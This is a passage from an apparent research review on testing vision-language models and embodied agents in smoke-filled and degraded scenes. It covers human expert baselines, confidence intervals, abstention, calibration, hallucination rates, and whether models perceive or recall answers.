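Smoke and darkness did not significantly change how well the agents chose among the rooms they had entered. In normal conditions, the open-weight models made a good choice 9 percentage points more often than chance, and the closed-weight models 16 points more often. In dense smoke, these advantages shrank by 9 and 10 points.

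Those drops aren't small, but they are not statistically significant. With only 16 buildings and large differences between models, the test could easily have missed a real effect. If the drops are real, the open-weight models did no better than random in dense smoke.

The score also leaves out the most likely harm, which is that the agent sends people to a worse room because it never reached a better one. The score compares only the rooms the agent entered and counts only the hazards it saw. Suppose the best gathering point in a school is a classroom two doorways away, but smoke keeps the agent in a corridor and a storeroom. The agent may get full marks for picking the storeroom, although people would be safer in the classroom.

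Even in clear air and with notes, the open-weight models entered only 9–41% of the rooms that were two or more doorways from the start. Agents enter even fewer rooms in smoke. A tester should therefore also report how often the agent reached the best room in the building, and how often it chose that room after reaching it.

### Room names and false reasons

La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether the agents chose rooms by their contents or by their names. They took the last prompt of each completed search in normal conditions and swapped the chosen room's name with another room's. They left the objects, doorways and current picture the same.

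GPT-6 Sol switched to the other room 35% of the time after the swap, compared with 4% when it received the original prompt again. The figures were 25% and 5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 41% and 1% for Qwen3-VL-235B. The effect was statistically significant for seven of the eleven models. Gemini 4 Argon switched 5% of the time in both cases.

After a swap, a "living room" could contain a fridge and a toaster, and the models often failed to act on the conflict between the name and the contents. Trusting the name can be reasonable, since the agent chose it earlier. The failure resembles the problem with outdated memories in the ice-grid game, and an agent that misnames a room in smoke could mislead itself in the same way.

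Gemini's result does not show that it ignores names. When Gemini received only the room names and doorways, it still picked its original room 70% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. In most buildings, the names and the contents point to the same room.

The agents' explanations were often wrong too. A program checked their statements about things like hazards, doorways and room size, and 21–40% of those it could verify were false, depending on the model and memory set-up. One of the researchers marked a sample of 200 statements by hand and agreed with the program on 94%. Gemini 4 Argon, which explored and mapped best, had the highest share of false statements, at 40% with notes. An incident commander should not accept an agent's choice just because the explanation sounds sensible.

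### How errors build up during a search

When a moving agent takes a wrong action, it changes the images it sees next. If an agent mistakes a cupboard for a doorway because of smoke, it may turn away from the exit and spend its next steps looking at the wrong wall.

In *FireNav*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model that follows written directions through simulated buildings. They ran it from the same starting points with clean views and with views degraded by a combination of smoke, poor light, glare, noise and blur. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with clean views to 41.8% with degraded ones. With a simulated robot body that could slip, fall or get stuck, the success rate dropped from 54.1% to 26.8%.

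They also recorded how often the agent came close enough to its goal at any point, even if it did not stop there. With the robot body, this rate fell from 68.2% with clean views to 43.0% with degraded ones. The runs that got that close also failed more often with degraded views, at 38% compared with 21% with clean ones.

Fire may reduce a VLM's performance less when other software builds the map. In *VULCAN* (Liu and Yan, 2026), a VLM received a map and chose which area each robot in a team would explore next. Its success rate was 66.6% in normal conditions and 66.0% in simulated fire. None of the four planning methods lost more than 3.5 points, though Liu and Yan describe the harm from fire as substantial. Their results are preliminary, and the robots searched for chairs, beds and other household objects as stand-ins for victims.

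The robots also took less dangerous routes with the VLM than with a simple greedy planner. Their total exposure to heat and smoke was 4.9 with the VLM and 11.2 with the greedy planner (lower is safer), a difference that measuring success alone would not show.

When an agent fails late in a search, a tester needs to know whether the last step was too hard or an earlier error caused the failure. *HospitalBench* (2026) describes a way to find out. A simulated robot works through a chain of hospital tasks until it fails one. The researchers then rerun that task alone, from a correct starting state and with the necessary facts supplied. If the robot now succeeds, earlier errors probably caused the failure. In a smoke-filled building, a tester could place the agent at the last doorway with a correct map and ask it to continue.

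A tester can also give agents the whole map at the start. This improved performance in *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), which suggests that finding their way around was one of the agents' main difficulties.

### What a real fire would add

The smoke in EMRD stays at the same density for a whole episode and nothing burns, so the agent loses nothing by thinking for a long time before it acts.

*FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates homes in which the fire keeps spreading while the model decides what to do. In one task, a single robot had to find and put out fires using a written list of the objects in its view. GPT-6.1 Terra explored 72% of the home but saved 19% of the property by value, while Claude Haiku 5.5 explored 37% and saved 24%. A high exploration score, which is a good sign in EMRD, can therefore mean that an agent spent too long looking around.

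The models also did worse with camera pictures than with written lists. In a task with four robots and several civilians, switching to pictures reduced the share of civilians evacuated by 19 to 50 percentage points. Unlike EMRD, this study included 15 people, so it can show whether a task is hard for everyone or only for models.

EMRD's stress tests also used only the set-up with notes. The notes prevent forgetting from affecting the results, but the tests don't show how well an agent would do if it had to remember a smoky building from its earlier pictures. Poor visibility and forgetting together could be worse than either one alone suggests.

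The closed-weight models might do better with more reasoning. To limit costs, La Malfa and colleagues set reasoning to low for Gemini 4 Argon and turned it off for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Extra reasoning did little to reduce visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, but it might help an agent recognise a kitchen it has already entered.

Movement is easier in EMRD than in a real building. If an agent asks to go through the leftmost doorway, the simulator takes it there as long as the doorway covers enough pixels, even if smoke hides it completely. A real robot would have to find the opening. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) tested a similar agent on a four-legged robot in 31 trials at two indoor sites. The agent was often good at recognising things and planning the next few moves. It failed mostly because it misjudged its own body, didn't check whether a movement had worked,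 or lost track of where things were between views.

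## Comparing models with human experts

A tester needs a human baseline, the score of people on the same test, to find out whether a person would have done better than EMRD's agents. That score depends heavily on who the people are and how they view the images.

### What a fair baseline needs

Most published human scores come with too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the reports for 101 visual question-answering benchmarks. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit, and only one stated the screen resolution.

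They then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, cut each to two options and gave them to 100 people online under four viewing conditions:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The picture for 0.08 seconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| The question, then the picture for 0.08 seconds | 68.7% |
| The picture for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
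| The question, then the picture for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat people in the first condition but only six beat them in the last. Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard because it is closest to how testers usually run models. For a test on smoke-filled images, the time limit should also match the time people would have on the job.

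People also need to see the detail in the picture. On V*, a benchmark with small objects in large photographs, the published human score is 98.95%. The people in HumanVQA scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions, when guessing would give 50%. They saw the pictures no more than 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in. At that width, a Fire360 panorama would need 573 pixels per inch to keep all its detail, far more than a typical monitor has. A tester should let people zoom in on the full picture. If the model receives a shrunken copy, a second group of people should see that copy, so the tester can measure how much shrinking lowers accuracy.

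People and models must also get the same answer options. On 192 of the questions, people who read the question first and took their time scored 73.6% with two options but 57.8% with the original two to five. A human score from two options therefore can't be used to judge a model that chose among four.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, calls for testers to report how many human experts took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. The number matters because experts differ. If three instructors score 75%, 85% and 90%, their average is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval for the average score of instructors like them runs from 64% to above 100%. Showing the same three people more images would not remove the uncertainty that comes from differences between instructors.

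Models also cannot replace the missing human participants. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each viewing condition. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points between conditions, while real people's accuracy varied by 14.

### Accuracy, agreement and the limit of the image

The correct answers should come from a source other than the people being tested. In a drill, a tester can put a mannequin in a room and record its position before the smoke arrives. Without such a record, the only reference is other people's judgment of what they saw.

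If five instructors look at a smoky picture of a room with a mannequin behind the sofa and all answer that the room is empty, they agree perfectly but their accuracy is zero.

The information in the pictures limits how well anyone can score. If smoke completely hides the mannequin in 20 of 100 pictures, people can only guess on those 20. Guesses on yes/no questions are right about half the time, so the highest expected score is about 90%, and an instructor who scores 88% is close to that limit.

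Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, measured accuracy and agreement separately. They applied 27 kinds of distortion to 100 photographs at five levels each, so the correct answers came from the software settings. Three people with imaging experience picked the kind and level of distortion from four options for 256 of the distorted pictures. They were right 60.2% of the time on average, and their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.46). Their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time (95% interval 59.4% to 71.5%). The best of 18 models, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 61.9% on the full set of 13,500 pictures.

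The model therefore beat the average person but not the panel. The panel's lead is doubtful, because the panel's score leaves out 23 pictures on which all three people gave different answers. If those counted as wrong, the panel would score 59.8%. Naming a distortion is a different skill from recognizing objects despite it, so these scores don't show whether the model or people would be better at finding a door in smoke.

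#### When there is no correct answer

Some useful questions, such as which object in a room matters most, have no answer independent of human judgment. For these questions, a tester can only measure how well a model agrees with people, and needs to know how well people agree with each other.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, estimated this for clear pictures of everyday scenes. They used an AI image editor to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs, and 227 people described the originals and the edited copies. Nobody saw two versions of the same scene. The importance of an object is:

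importance = 1 − average similarity of the descriptions with and without it

The similarity between two descriptions is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If people describe a kitchen in much the same way after a chair disappears, the chair's importance is low.

About ten people described each edited picture, and Wen and colleagues split them into two groups of five. The two groups agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes. The 19 models agreed with the first group on that object in only 57–65% of scenes.

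The 73% is a useful reference but not a strict ceiling, because five people are a small sample. Suppose each scene has one object that matters most to people in general, and a group of five identifies it 85% of the time. Two such groups would agree in about 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%, of scenes if they never chose the same wrong object. A model that always identified the right object would agree with either group in 85% of scenes.

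The models gave more weight to large objects than people did, and less to whether somebody was in the scene. That would be a problem in a search for casualties, although nobody has tested whether it also happens with smoke-filled images. A training centre could use the same method by asking two groups of instructors which hazard a crew should deal with first.

### Firefighters and degraded thermal images

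The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, was testing firefighters on degraded thermal images long before VLMs existed, to find out how good an image a fire service camera has to produce. In the task described in *Evaluation of Image Quality of Thermal Imagers used by the Fire Service* (Amon and Lock, 2009), firefighters looked at a thermal image and clicked on the fire hazard or on a "No Hazard" button. The researchers had degraded the contrast, brightness, resolution and noise of the images to five levels each.

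Combinations of these factors mattered at least as much as the factors did separately. The resulting formula for a firefighter's chance of success includes a constant, the four factors, their squares, and the product of each pair. Contrast and brightness had a particularly strong joint effect. Most of the VLM tests so far degrade images in only one way at a time, so adding up their accuracy drops could poorly predict a model's accuracy in a room that is both dark and full of smoke.

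In *Image Quality Testing*, Jendzurski, Paulter and colleagues analysed two rounds of this work, from 2007 and 2011. Their charts show 14 firefighters in the first round and 11 in the second. Both rounds started from 180 good pictures of homes and offices, of which 150 contained a hazard and all contained harmless warm objects. The researchers knew from the good picture where each hazard was. A click counted as correct if its distance from the hazard was at most half the distance between the hazard and the nearest harmless object.

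| | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of damage per picture | 25 | 55 |
| Degraded pictures | 4,500 | 9,900 |
| Pictures on which firefighters did worse than guessing | 1,185 (26%) | 7,762 (78%) |

The second round deliberately included extremely poor pictures, which explains much of the increase. With pictures this poor, the limit is probably the image rather than the firefighter's skill.

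Firefighters may have scored below chance because they pressed "No Hazard" when they couldn't make anything out, rather than because they saw hazards in the wrong places. "No Hazard" is the wrong answer for five out of six pictures. A "cannot tell" option would have separated these cases from real mistakes. It would do the same for models, whose accuracy on Fire360 also fell below chance in heavy smoke.

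#### Scoring hits against false alarms

Jendzurski and colleagues score each firefighter with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A firefighter with an 80% hit rate and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68. One with a 90% hit rate and 50% false alarms has a d′ of only 1.28, despite finding more hazards. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell hazards from harmless objects. A tester can use d′ to compare a cautious person with a model that raises many alarms, but should still report both rates.

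The firefighter study left pictures with scores below chance out of the d′ calculation, and suggested also dropping firefighters with a d′ of zero or less when fitting the formula. These exclusions make sense for setting a camera standard, because guesses would distort it. They would be unfair in a comparison with a model, because they remove the pictures and people that lower the human score. A tester should choose the pictures before seeing anyone's answers.

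They also argue that fewer than 20 people can be enough, because firefighters have similar training and perform alike. This is less convincing because people who may have been guessing need to be screened out.

Researchers could give a VLM the same test, but suitable images are hard to get. *Infrared distortions* (International Fire and Safety Journal, 2026) reports that no public collection of firefighting thermal images has quality scores from people, and that laboratory results often fail to match the image quality crews get in the field. ThermEval compares people with recent models, but its images show no fires.

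### The human scores in Fire360

Tiwari and colleagues report expert scores for all five Fire360 tasks, but not how many experts took the tests, how much time they had, how large the pictures were or whether anyone could zoom in.

The source of the correct answers is also a problem. The dataset's creator labelled the videos, and two certified fire safety researchers checked the labels. If those two also took the tests, their scores partly measure agreement with their own earlier decisions. Outside instructors reviewed 15% of the labels and confirmed 93.7% of those, so some of the labels they did not review could be wrong. Agreement between annotators was slightly lower in heavy smoke (κ = 0.85) than overall.

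The annotators settled unclear cases by looking at several frames and at standard procedures, but a model gets only one frame per question. If the experts could watch the video too, part of their lead comes from having more evidence. To check this, a tester could show new instructors only the frame the model received, at the same resolution.

For TOR, the task of finding fire-damaged objects, the paper calls 83.5% both the experts' accuracy and "human agreement". If it is agreement, it does not measure how often the experts were right. Two experts who were each right about 91% of the time and never made the same mistake would agree on about 83% of the targets. If they shared some mistakes, they could agree just as often but be less accurate.

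Errors in the ground-truth boxes may also limit the score. Tiwari and colleagues warn that human scores may understate what is possible in ambiguous cases, and give the example of 15% of boxes being misaligned by the panorama's distortion. If all of those boxes were misaligned enough to reject a correct answer, nobody could score above 85%, and the experts would almost have reached that limit.

### How much of the gap could be chance

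TOR has only 154 targets, and a different 154 would give somewhat different scores. For a score p on n independent targets, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-4o's score of 39.8% has a standard error of 3.9 points, which gives an interval of plus or minus 7.7 points, or about 32% to 48%. Tiwari and colleagues report an interval of 37.6% to 42.2%, which would require about 1,700 targets.

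The researchers used bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 random samples of the results, with repeats allowed within each sample, and recalculating the score for each. With 154 targets per sample, this method gives nearly the same interval as the formula, regardless of the number of samples. They may have counted about 11 runs on each target as separate targets, which would produce roughly the published width. They also describe GPT-4o's interval as wider than those of CLIP and BLIP-2, but all three are 4.6 points wide.

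The experts lead GPT-4o by 43.7 points, which is too large a gap for the margins of error to matter much. GPT-4o's margin is 7.7 points and the experts' is 5.9, which combine to √(7.7² + 5.9²), or 9.7. The interval for the lead is therefore about 34 to 53 points, if the experts' 83.5% is accuracy and other experts would do about as well.

#### Comparing results target by target

GPT-4o's lead of 4.7 points over BLIP-2 is much less certain. If the two scores came from separate sets of targets, the margin would be about 11 points. But both models had the same targets, so a paired comparison can be more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend one, since it requires no extra data. The standard error of the difference (SE) is:

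SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and GPT-4o's is the 0.039 above. The correlation r is high if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same targets.

GPT-4o found about 61 targets and BLIP-2 found 54. If GPT-4o alone found eight of them and BLIP-2 alone found one, the correlation between their results (r) is about 0.9, and the interval for GPT-4o's lead is roughly 1 to 8 points. If GPT-4o alone found 40 and BLIP-2 alone found 33, r is about 0 and the interval is −6 to 15 points. The published totals fit both cases, so we can't tell from them which model is better.

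#### Resampling by frame

These calculations treat all 154 targets as independent, but the targets come from 87 frames, and one patch of smoke can hide two of them. If results for targets in the same frame always matched, the test would have only about 87 independent results. GPT-4o's interval would then widen to roughly 30% to 50%, and the interval for the experts' lead would be about 31 to 57 percentage points.

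*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that adds the correlation between related questions to the standard error. Bootstrapping whole frames deals with the same problem and also keeps the results paired:

1. Draw 87 frames at random from the 87, with repeats allowed.
2. Keep every target in each of those frames, along with the experts' and the model's results on it.
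3. Subtract the model's score from the experts' score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For questions about video, the tester should sample whole videos rather than individual frames, because frames from the same drill are not independent. To estimate how other experts would do, the tester should also sample the experts at random.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence interval formula for groups of fewer than a few hundred questions. The Fire360 poster reports 6.1% accuracy for GPT-4o in heavy smoke, which would fit two right answers out of 33. For that sample, the usual formula gives an interval from −2% to 14%, although accuracy can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 2% to 20%.

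### What experts use besides the picture

Firefighters in a dark corridor keep a hand on the wall or the hose to find the way back. They feel a door for heat before opening it, and may strike the floor with a tool to test it before stepping forward. They can hear voices, the fire and the alarm on a colleague's air pack through smoke. Crew members call out what they find, and the commander outside may have a floor plan.

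Experts also learn from training where to look. Tiwari and colleagues note that responders rely on their memory of procedures to find tools and judge hazards. Someone who knows that crews search along the walls can guess where a half-hidden colleague is, much as a model guesses from its language prior. Such guesses are often right, but tests of both people and models should include a few pictures where the usual pattern doesn't hold.

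Fire360's tests do not use the sound in its recordings. An expert's score on a silent, still picture is therefore weak evidence of how well the same person would do in the building. The score could understate the expert's ability because the other senses are missing, or overstate it because the expert is not exhausted or looking through a wet mask during the test.

To measure how well a model reads images, testers should give human experts exactly what the model gets. They need a separate comparison, in which the experts have everything they normally use, including their thermal camera, to measure whether the model would improve on current practice.

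### Testing a person and a model together

In most proposed uses, a firefighter or instructor would see the model's answer and then decide what to do. Separate scores for the person and the model can't predict how well the two would perform together.

Suppose a firefighter alone finds 80 of 100 casualties and a model alone finds 70. If their misses are independent and the firefighter always knows which answer to trust when they disagree, together they find 94. If the model misses everyone the firefighter misses, they find 80 at best. If the firefighter always adopts the model's answers, they find 70, which is fewer than the firefighter would find alone.

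Some evidence suggests that people and models miss different things. In HumanVQA, each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong even when they had read the question first and taken their time. For the 11 strongest models that generate text, three-quarters of these questions came from three benchmarks, including V*. But the people couldn't zoom in, so a magnifying tool might have helped them as much as a model would.

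The only figures comparing firefighters with and without a tool are for thermal cameras, and they are second-hand. In *Thermal Imagers with Martin Veit* (2025), an episode of the Fire Science Show podcast, the fire researcher Veit recalled a US study of searches in smoke-filled buildings. Firefighters found the person about 40% of the time without a thermal camera and 99% of the time with one. A thermal camera captures evidence that the eye can't see, whereas a VLM given an ordinary picture can only interpret what the picture already shows, so its gain would probably be much smaller. That gain should add to what the camera already provides.

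To test firefighters working with the model, a training centre could divide its scenes into two sets. Half the firefighters would search the first set alone and the second with the model, and the other half would do the reverse. Each firefighter would therefore work with and without the model, always with their usual thermal camera, and never see the same scene twice.

The test should include the model's real mistakes, because firefighters who see only correct answers have no reason to check them. In some scenes with the model, the firefighter would answer alone, then see the model's answer and answer again. The tester could then count how often firefighters changed a wrong answer to a right one, and how often they did the opposite. Answering twice takes time and may make people more careful, so other scenes should show the model's answer from the start, as it would appear in a real search.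 Response time also matters, because a firefighter who stops to read a screen is using up air.

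## Testing whether models admit they cannot see, and whether image repair helps

When a model answers "I cannot tell", a firefighter knows to move closer, raise a thermal camera or check by hand. A confident wrong answer gives the firefighter no sign that a check is needed, so a tester has to count wrong answers separately from "I cannot tell" answers.

Some teams also try to repair a poor image before the model answers. Repair can bring out a faint door edge, but it can also erase a casualty or make a stain look like a doorway. The repaired picture looks clear, so the model may answer without flagging uncertainty, and the firefighter may not doubt the picture.

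### Abstention, coverage and selective accuracy

Abstention means declining to answer because the image does not contain enough evidence. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct.

Suppose a tester asks two models 100 questions, each about a picture of a smoky room. The answer is visible in 70 of the pictures. Smoke completely hides it in the other 30, where the correct response is "cannot tell".

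| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66 | 54 |
| Wrong answers, evidence visible | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong answers, evidence hidden | 30 | 5 |
| "Cannot tell", evidence visible | 0 | 15 |
| "Cannot tell", evidence hidden | 0 | 25 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 66% | 90% |

A benchmark that counts every "cannot tell" as wrong would rank Model A above Model B, 66% to 54%. Counting Model B's 25 justified abstentions as correct would put Model B ahead, 79% to 66%.

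Whether Model A or Model B is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. If an abstention delays a crew by one minute and a wrong answer delays it by w minutes, Model A causes a total delay of 34w minutes and Model B causes 6w + 40. Model B is therefore better if a wrong answer causes a delay of more than about 1.4 minutes, and missing a casualty is far worse than a delay of that length.

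Selective accuracy means little without coverage, because a model that answered only the two easiest questions could score 100%. It also helps to report how often a model abstains when it could have answered (15 of 70 for Model B) and how often it answers when it should have abstained (5 of 30).

As smoke thickens, a model should answer fewer questions (lower coverage), but its accuracy on those it does answer (selective accuracy) should stay roughly steady. Testing this requires severity levels based on physical measurements. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) studies accuracy, confidence and abstention along a physical scale of visibility.

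### Models seldom abstain unprompted

Removing the image is the simplest test, since no model can then see the answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA and Qwen3-8B answered "no" to all 300 yes/no questions when they had no image, and never answered "unknown". The correct answer was "no" for half of the questions, so both models scored 50%. With parts of the images blacked out, LLaVA missed up to 39% of the "yes" answers and still never answered "unknown".

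Blur gives a similar result. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Many answers stayed the same at every step, and most of those were right. An answer that doesn't change as smoke thickens can therefore mean that the model handles smoke well, or that it could answer without the image.

To tell these apart, a tester needs some questions whose correct answer is "yes" and some whose correct answer is "no". *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually covered medical images with noise until nothing was visible. At that point, the model still answered 34 of the 64 "no" questions correctly, but only 3 of the 64 "yes" questions, mostly because its answers had drifted towards "no". A test with only "no" questions would have made the model look fairly robust.

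The wording of the prompt also affects the results. With clear photographs of skin lesions and an otherwise complete prompt, accuracy was 98.8% when the prompt offered the option to abstain and 87.3% when it did not. The instruction about abstaining should therefore be the same at every severity level and match the one the finished system will use.

In driving, the expected answer often depends on the weather. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) edits the weather in a road scene and measures how often the model's answer changes. In one example, PaliGemma-3B changed its answer between clear weather, fog, rain and snow, while Moondream-2B gave the same answer every time. The models also seemed to have learned that the answer to questions about headlights or slowing down is usually "yes" at night. A changed answer shows only that the image affected the answer, so the tester still has to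 check that the new one is right.

### Whether stated confidence is any use

Instead of waiting for a model to abstain, a system can use selective prediction, which means asking the model for its confidence and discarding every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), this works only if raising the threshold reduces errors and confidence falls when the evidence gets worse. In the paper's tests on video, confidence fell too little as the evidence got worse.

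A confidence threshold chosen on clear images could be dangerous in smoke. Suppose answers with at least 80% confidence are right 95% of the time in clear air. If smoke cuts accuracy to 50% but the model still states 85% confidence in every answer, all of them pass the threshold and half are wrong.

The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 answers have 90% confidence but 70% accuracy, and 40 have 60% confidence but 50% accuracy, the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10, or 16 percentage points.

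Borszukovszki and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur or compression at five severity levels. According to the summary in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the error grew with severity and the models were overconfident throughout. Calibration was better when models refused more often. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

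The same paper compares two small models' stated confidence with their internal confidence, which comes from the probabilities they assign to possible answers. Internal confidence was the better guide to errors. Open models provide these probabilities, but a fire service that uses a closed model may get only the stated confidence. Choosing a larger model may not help much. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) cites research on text-only models in which calibration improved with size mainly because accuracy rose, while overconfidence persisted at every size.

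Asking the model to reason first is not a reliable fix either. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence that models stated with and without access to their own reasoning, and checked whether they gave more confidence to sound reasoning than to flawed reasoning. Stated confidence depended little on the content of the reasoning, and training to improve calibration sometimes made this worse. A model could therefore write that smoke covers most of the doorway and still report 90% confidence that the doorway is clear. ECE would not reveal this, because its calculation does not include the reasoning.

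*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to give separate confidence scores for what they see and for their reasoning. With an image of a gas mask in smoke, an instructor would look for a better frame if the model had low confidence in what it saw, and check the safety rule if it had low confidence in its reasoning. To estimate how much an answer relies on the picture, the training method alters the picture and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift.

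### Invented objects, omissions and misjudged safety

A scene description can be wrong in several ways at once, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, use three measures:

- Hallucination rate: for each picture, the number of kinds of object that the model mentions but that are not there, divided by all the kinds it mentions. The final figure is the average over all pictures.
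- Critical omission rate: the share of pictures in which the model leaves out at least one kind of safety-critical object, such as a pedestrian or traffic sign.
- Safety misinterpretation rate: the share of pictures in which its answer to "Is it safe to proceed forward?" differs from the reference answer.

If a street has a car, a road and a pedestrian, and the model lists a car, a road and a bicycle, its hallucination rate for that picture is one-third. The picture also counts as a critical omission because the model left out the pedestrian.

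Cheng and Li used street photographs from Cityscapes, a collection with a label for every pixel. They added motion blur, darkness with noise, or a black rectangle, each at three severity levels. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which match pictures to text, and Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that writes its answers. The table shows Qwen2-VL's results for clean pictures and the strongest level of each kind of damage.

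| Picture | Hallucination rate | Critical omission rate | Gave a clear safety answer | Clear and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12% | 72% | 4% | 0% |
| Darkness | 15% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Motion blur | 17% | 86% | 16% | 0% |
| Black rectangle over 25% | 9% | 78% | 22% | 2% |

Most of the omissions already occurred on clean pictures, although Cheng and Li conclude that degradation causes severe failures. CLIP and SigLIP had even higher omission rates on clean pictures, at 94% and 92%. These two models returned only a fixed number of top-ranked objects, so a busy street could contain more critical objects than they could list.

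The changes are also uncertain. Qwen2-VL's omission rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 pictures per condition. With a sample that small, each rate would have a margin of error of about 12 points, almost as large as the 14-point rise for motion blur, from 72% to 86%.

The safety results are more informative when separated into coverage (the share of questions answered clearly) and selective accuracy (the share of those clear answers that were correct). Cheng and Li count vague answers as failures, which gives Qwen2-VL a misinterpretation rate of 98–100% in every condition. Averaged over all ten conditions, its coverage was 12%, and about 5% of its clear answers were correct. Guessing would get about half right, so the model may nearly always have given one answer where the reference had the other. A crew needs a model that gives fewer clear answers when visibility is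 poor, but Qwen2-VL's coverage was lowest on clean and slightly darkened pictures and highest behind the largest rectangle, so its vagueness was not a sign that it had noticed poor visibility.

CLIP's misinterpretation rate fell from 58% on clean pictures to 24% on pictures with medium motion blur. Blur is unlikely to have improved the model's ability to interpret the pictures. If most streets in the test had the same reference answer, a shift in the model's default answer would have been enough to lower the rate.

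In a fire test, the omission rate should be based on a separate list of objects that people can still see in the degraded picture. Cheng and Li take their list from the clean picture, so a model loses marks for not mentioning a cyclist whom the black rectangle hides completely. When smoke completely hides an object, the model should report that part of the view is blocked.

Safety also depends on what the system does when the model abstains. In one example, a GPT model answered that it was not safe to drive across a junction full of cyclists. When a black rectangle covered the centre of the view, the model changed its answer to "uncertain". That change would be dangerous in a car that carries on until it receives a clear "no", but not in one that stops whenever the model is uncertain.

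Hedging is not the same as abstaining. Yara gives models a hallucination score, with higher values meaning more dangerous answers:

H-Score = fabrication + 0.5 × overconfidence − 0.3 × uncertainty

Each term comes from the words in the answer, such as "clearly" for overconfidence and "might be" for uncertainty. A description that invents a casualty but hedges four times would score 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. A correct description that contains the word "clearly" could score 0.5, which counts as worse on this scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 0.44 on clean pictures to −0.05 on grey ones, which Yara describes as safer, but the model may just have hedged more.

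### Answering from memory after the picture has changed

A model that has learned the answer to a question from text may give that answer without checking the image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 classic visual illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles of equal size look different because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models can learn from text that the right answer is "the same size", so the paper also tested altered pictures that reversed the right answer, for example by making one circle larger.

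They also made control pictures without the surrounding circles or other features that create the illusion. These test whether a model can make the same comparison when the picture doesn't resemble a famous illusion. For each picture, they asked both whether the two targets were the same and whether they were different, and counted a result as correct only if both answers were right.

| Model | Original illusion | Changed illusion | Original control | Changed control |
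|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9% | 15.6% | 89.3% | 24.2% |

GPT-5's score fell by 87 points when the illusion changed, but by only 44 when the control picture changed. So it could often detect the difference, but usually missed it in a picture that resembled a famous illusion. Qwen3-VL-32B lost about as much on the controls as on the illusions, so memory of the illusions can't be the main cause of its errors. It may be poor at comparing sizes, or it may be biased toward answering "the same". Averaging scores on the original and changed illusions would hide these patterns, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 would each score about 48%.

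GPT-5 gave consistent answers to the two opposite questions 92% of the time across the different types of picture, but both answers were right only 61% of the time. Reversed questions can therefore expose a model that always answers "no", but not one that answers consistently from a wrong idea of the scene.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score rose by 64 points on the changed pictures but fell by 84 on the originals, so the instruction seems to have replaced one bias with another. Telling a model to "answer only if you can see it" could likewise make it abstain on clear pictures, so that instruction needs testing on those too.

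All of these pictures were clear, and the models date from 2025. An equivalent fire test would use a familiar scene with one important change, such as an exit sign above a bricked-up doorway. The tester would show the scene first in clear air and then in smoke. If a model reports an exit even in clear air, a better camera will not solve the problem.

### Testing the repair and the model together

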